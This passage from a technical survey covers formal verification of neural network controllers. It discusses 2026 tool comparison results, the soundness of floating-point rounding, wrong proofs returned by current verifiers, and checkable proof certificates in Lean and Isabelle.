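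These are the 2026 results. The tools entered different numbers of instances.

| Tool | Main methods | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | Linear bounds, Taylor models, splitting | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | Zonotopes, Taylor models | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | Intervals and polytopes with CROWN | 4 | 2 | 0 |

CORA proved the quadrotor requirement in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 3,466 seconds. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide. But on the double pendulum with the less robust controller, CROWN-Reach finished in 67 seconds and JuliaReach in 825, while CORA's result was inconclusive.

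How a controller is trained can affect verification time as much as the choice of tool. The navigation benchmark has one controller trained in the ordinary way and one trained on sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds on the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds on the set-trained one.

Whether the single pendulum meets its requirement depends on how the system is modeled. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved the requirement for a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds. Immrax models the command as changing continuously, which makes the requirement false, and it is also false in the Euler version. Sasaki and colleagues list attitude control as another case where immrax's result differs, but their results table marks it as disproved while their text describes it as verified.

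CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, is one of two benchmarks that remain especially hard. The controller updates its command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. Only CORA proved the requirement, and only after reducing each starting range to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

No tool has proved the full spacecraft docking problem, in which the spacecraft must obey a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target. Sasaki and colleagues blame this nonlinear requirement, but the starting set also leaves almost no room for error. The highest starting speed is 0.396, and the limit at the nearest starting point is 0.403, so an overestimate of 0.007 is enough to spoil the proof. JuliaReach proved a version with the starting velocities halved. POLAR-Express proved a docking problem in 2023, but with a small range of positions and a fixed starting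 velocity.

The contest's controllers all have at most about a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. Akinwande and colleagues describe a harder case, an emergency braking system that works from camera images. A generative network stands in for the camera, so the verifier has to bound that network and the controller together. Earlier researchers combined as many as three control steps into one network and bounded it with alpha-beta-CROWN. They could neither prove nor disprove safety for 38.7% of the combinations of distance and speed.

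### Closed-loop tools on graphics processors

CROWN-Reach computes its network bounds on a GPU but its Taylor models on CPUs. The number of terms in a Taylor model varies during a calculation, whereas GPUs work best on arrays of fixed size. DiffReach, which Shen and Chou released in 2026, moves the whole calculation to the GPU by fixing the form of the polynomial. The polynomial for each state variable has a constant, linear terms and, optionally, products of time with those linear terms. All other nonlinear terms go into the remainder.

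For a system with 72 state variables, this takes about 10,600 coefficients, compared with about 200,000 for full quadratics that include time. Using fewer coefficients makes the remainder larger when the system curves strongly. DiffReach uses CROWN's backward bounds for the network.

DiffReach can also calculate how its bounds change when the network's weights or the planned actions change. Shen and Chou use this to train controllers that are easier to verify and to choose actions that keep the set of possible future states small. They tested the planner on a quadrotor and on a robot that pushes a T-shaped object, including on real hardware. When a neural network also predicts how the object moves, the guarantee applies to that learned model. It holds for the real object only if the allowed uncertainty covers the model's errors.

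## Rounding errors and checkable proofs

The soundness arguments for all these methods assume exact arithmetic. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round almost every result, so a program that follows a sound method can still return a bound that excludes a possible value.

Suppose a computer rounds every result to the nearest number with two significant digits. A neuron adds three inputs, x1 in [0, 1] and x2 and x3 in [0, 0.04], so its true maximum is 1.08. A verifier that adds the upper endpoints from left to right gets 1 + 0.04 = 1.04, which rounds to 1.0. Adding the second 0.04 gives 1.0 again. The verifier has therefore produced a false proof that the neuron never exceeds 1.

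Exact arithmetic in the verifier would fix that error, but a correct proof about the formula could still be wrong about the device that runs it. The neuron never exceeds 1.08 in exact arithmetic, but a device that keeps two significant digits and adds the small inputs first gets 0.08, then 1.08, which it rounds to 1.1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, argues that verification should target the deployed network, whereas even verifiers with a soundness proof bound the full-precision model.

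### Rounding the verifier's bounds safely

For intervals, the remedy is outward rounding, which means rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the example, 1.04 becomes 1.1 and then 1.14 becomes 1.2, so the upper bound is loose but sound. The program must round the input ranges outward too, because even 0.1 has no exact binary representation. The loss per operation is tiny in ordinary number formats. Rounding to the nearest number changes a 32-bit number by at most about 6 parts in 100 million and a 64-bit number by about 1 part in 10¹⁶.

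The coefficients of an affine form have no safe rounding direction, because a later layer may add or subtract them. The program therefore rounds each coefficient to the nearest number and covers the error with a noise symbol. With two digits, multiplying 1 + 0.27·e1 by 0.33 should give 0.33 + 0.0891·e1. The program stores 0.089 and adds the missing 0.0001 as a separate term:

0.33 + 0.089·e1 + 0.0001·e2

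One new symbol can cover all the rounding errors of an operation, as long as the program rounds their sum up.

COSY INFINITY puts rounding errors in a Taylor model's coefficients into its remainder. This is safe because, if every variable lies in [−1, 1], so does every product of variables, so an error of 0.0001 in any coefficient changes the polynomial by at most 0.0001. Revol, Berz and Makino proved in *Taylor models and floating-point arithmetic* (2005) that COSY's algorithms for adding two Taylor models, multiplying them, and multiplying one by a constant all return valid enclosures. Eckmann, Koch and Wittwer's earlier version of Taylor models stored every coefficient as a narrow interval instead.

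In a deep network, however, errors in a remainder can grow quickly. Each of the random orthogonal layers described at the start widens intervals about eightfold, so ten of them would turn a 32-bit rounding error of 0.00000006 into about 60. With 64-bit numbers, the result would be only about 0.0000001.

### Who first controlled rounding for networks

Krukowski and colleagues ran their affine forms and doubletons on CAPD, a C++ library with outward-rounded intervals. They wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, their approach was the first to deal with rounding errors and obtain guaranteed bounds, but this claim is too broad. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) lists three earlier tools that round outwards: DeepZ from 2018, DeepPoly from 2019 and a 2021 version of the same kind of analysis for graphics processors. Krukowski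 and colleagues may still have been the first to account for rounding errors with doubletons in a network.

The earlier tools guarantee only their bounds. Such tools typically call an optimization solver to settle the cases that the bounds leave open, and that solver may not round safely. Tsao and Talbot gave the commercial solver Gurobi a system of equations in six unknown angles, and three of the six values it returned lay just outside the guaranteed ranges from an interval solver. The gaps were around 10⁻¹⁴, too small to matter in most applications, but ruling out every counterexample requires a guarantee.

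### Wrong proofs from current verifiers

Tsao and Talbot's own program, JET, uses outward-rounded intervals on a graphics processor. It passes bounds forwards through the network and backwards from the assumption that the requirement fails. When the bounds are inconclusive, it splits the input set and tests the midpoint of each piece as a possible counterexample.

They compared it with four other verifiers on nine problems from SAT-ReLU, a set of 100 problems with known answers from the 2025 contest. Each network has one hidden layer. They limited each problem to five minutes and switched off the counterexample searches that most of the tools normally run first.

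| Tool | Processor | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | CPU | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | GPU | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT | CPU or GPU | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT, sound rounding | CPU | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT | GPU | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou | CPU | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET | CPU or GPU | 2 | 0 | 7 |

Every wrong answer was a "holds" verdict on a requirement that has a counterexample. In the contest itself, alpha-beta-CROWN answered the whole set correctly, using different settings that included a counterexample search. Such a search can hide a faulty proof by finding the counterexample first, but it gives no protection when the counterexample is hard to find. Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to rounding but did not trace any of them to a particular operation, so other faults in the programs remain possible.

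JET made no mistakes, but both of its answers were counterexamples. It proved no claims, so the test provides little evidence of how useful its proofs would be.

The study also doesn't report how much sound arithmetic slows verification on a GPU. JET timed out often, but that may be because of its loose interval bounds or the way it breaks each layer into small constraints. PyRAT's sound mode timed out on eight problems, which Tsao and Talbot attribute to constantly switching the processor's rounding direction. PyRAT has no sound mode on GPUs because PyTorch, the library it uses there, doesn't let a program choose the rounding direction.

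### Covering the network as deployed

Outward-rounded intervals cover a device's rounding if the verifier performs the same operations as the device, in the same order and number format. Each result on the device then lies between the exact result rounded down and the exact result rounded up.

Methods that cancel terms lose this property. *Static Analysis of Numerical Algorithms* (Goubault and Putot, 2006) gives the example ((x + y) − y) − x. Affine arithmetic cancels the terms and returns exactly 0. But with x = 0.1 and y = 2, a device using 32-bit numbers returns about −0.0000001, which is outside that bound. To cover the device's results, an affine method must add an error term for each rounding on the device, separately from the errors in its own coefficients.

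The form of those terms affects how fast the error grows. Goubault and Putot repeatedly replace x with x − a·x, where a is between 0 and 1, so the true value shrinks or stays the same. If an interval holds the accumulated rounding error, each step multiplies that error by 1 + a, and in their test it dominated the bound after about 120 steps. With noise symbols, the old errors shrink along with x, but every operation in every step may require a new symbol.

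For a neuron with n inputs, there is a standard error bound that holds for every order of summation, barring overflow and underflow:

error ≤ n·u/(1 − n·u) · Σ|wi·xi|

Here u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. Adding this amount to each neuron's range covers any device that uses the format, regardless of the order in which it adds the terms. For 1,000 inputs and 32-bit numbers, the factor in front of the sum is about 0.00006. For 16-bit numbers it is about 0.95, which makes the bound almost useless unless the device does the additions in a wider format, as many do. For heavily quantized networks, treating the rounding as part of the network, as Debbas and colleagues did, is better.

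The most direct approach is to verify the network's program code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 problems. No tool proved more than 76 claims. CBMC gave the most correct answers (375) but, in the same configuration, reported 69 violations that did not exist. ESBMC's basic configuration gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones.

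### A verified Taylor model library

Even with careful rounding, bounds can be wrong if the method itself contains a mistake. Makino and Berz proposed shrink wrapping to reduce the wrapping effect in Taylor models, and published a theorem to justify it. Bünger's *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited* (2017) gave examples that pointed to a flaw in the theorem, and supplied a corrected version.

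A proof assistant guards against such mistakes by checking every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. In *Taylor Models*, Traut and Immler (2025) used the proof assistant Isabelle to verify a Taylor model program. Their main theorem is that whenever the program returns an enclosure for an expression, the enclosure contains the true result for all values of the variables in [−1, 1], even with rounding in the coefficients. The program handles exponentials and division, which are enough to build tanh, and maxima, which are enough for ReLU.

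Their examples are much smaller than a useful network. They test whether polynomials in three, four and six variables are positive over a box, which the program splits where necessary. Isabelle runs these examples as compiled code, so a user has to trust its code generator and compiler as well as its logical core. There is also a small gap, because Isabelle confirms that the splitting program returns "true", but the library has no theorem that this answer implies positivity.

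### Checking the result instead of the program

Verifying a whole program is slow, and every change to it can require new proofs. It is often easier to have an unverified program export a certificate, which records its result in enough detail for a small verified program to check.

*Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (Qian and Platzer, 2026) does this for Taylor models of differential equations. The certificate contains the polynomial and remainder for every time step. The checker repeats the insertion test from the previous section on each Taylor model. It also confirms that each step's final set fits inside the next step's starting set and that the enclosures meet the safety requirement.

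They extracted 17 certificates from Ariadne, Flow* and JuliaReach, for systems with two to seven state variables. Their checker, written in the proof assistant Lean, accepted all eight from Ariadne and rejected all nine from the other two tools. The accepted certificates ranged from 6 to 767 megabytes and took between 16 seconds and 31 minutes to check. Ariadne's algorithms had already received unusual scrutiny through work to validate them in the proof assistant Coq, which Collins, Niqui and Revol describe in *A Taylor Function Calculus for Hybrid System Analysis*.

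A rejected certificate means only that this check can't confirm the enclosure, which may still be correct. But the rejections led Qian and Platzer to real errors on a simpler problem, the equation dx/dt = x². For starting values in [7/8, 9/8], Flow* reported that a safety requirement holds, although one trajectory violates it. Its upper bound was too low by about 0.00000013, and the bound from the solver that JuliaReach uses was too low by 0.0000018. Both gaps are far larger than the rounding error of a 64-bit operation, so a mistake in the algorithms is a more likely cause than rounding alone. These errors are a good reason to want certificates for the neural controller results that CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach obtained with related software, though they don't refute those results.

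A user of the Lean checker still has to trust Lean's core, its compiler and the formal statement of the problem. Qian and Platzer also wrote a checker for KeYmaera X, a prover with a small core designed for such systems. This checker was far slower, taking 459 seconds to check the first 10 of 10,001 steps on one problem. Both checkers handle only polynomial differential equations, so a closed loop would need a separate certificate for its neural network controller.

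### Linking a network verifier to a proof assistant

In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) split the proof in two. A network verifier such as Marabou proves a property of the controller, and a proof assistant proves that any controller with this property keeps the system safe. Their Vehicle software translates a single statement of the property for both tools, so the two proofs can't use different versions of it.

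One example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. The wind changes by at most 1 per time step, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25. The controller reads the current and previous sensor values, s and s_old, and returns a change in sideways velocity. The verifier has to prove that, whenever both readings are within ±3.25,

|controller(s, s_old) + 2·s − s_old| < 1.25.

Substituting this into the equations of motion cancels the car's position and velocity. The only terms left in the next position are the change in wind (at most 1), sensor noise (at most 0.75, three times the largest single error) and the controller's deviation (below 1.25). The car therefore stays within 3 units of the centre and the next reading stays within ±3.25, so the same argument applies at the following step. This proves safety for all time, whereas the reachability tools in the previous section cover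 a fixed number of steps.

Daggitt and colleagues completed this proof in four proof assistants: Agda, Rocq (the new name for Coq), Isabelle and Imandra. They also used Rocq to prove the safety of a medical device with a neural controller in continuous time. The proof assistant accepts the network property from the verifier without checking it, and Tsao and Talbot note recent reports of possible soundness problems in Marabou. The specification uses real numbers, so the proof does not cover the device's rounding. The car's controller has only two inputs, and a property this compact would be hard to state for a controller that reads camera images.

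### What to ask of a published certificate

- **Which arithmetic produced this result?** A tool's name is not enough, since PyRAT rounds soundly on one kind of processor and not on the other. The answer should also cover any external solver that the tool called.
- **How large is the margin?** A proof that clears its threshold by 0.01 can absorb a rounding error of 0.001 on the device, provided that someone has bounded that error. A proof that clears it by 0.0000001 needs an analysis of the exact number format and order of operations.
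- **Can another program check it?** A log that ends in "holds" only records the verifier's answer. A checkable certificate includes the intermediate bounds or cases, and the publisher should name the checker and list what it takes on trust.
- **What exactly does the theorem say?** Certificates can run to hundreds of megabytes, so nobody will read them line by line. The network file, the input set and the requirement should be short enough to inspect separately, and the checker should confirm that the certificate proves that statement.
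- **Has the tool faced false claims with its counterexample search switched off?** On problems with known violations, this shows whether the proof method itself ever returns "holds" when it should not.
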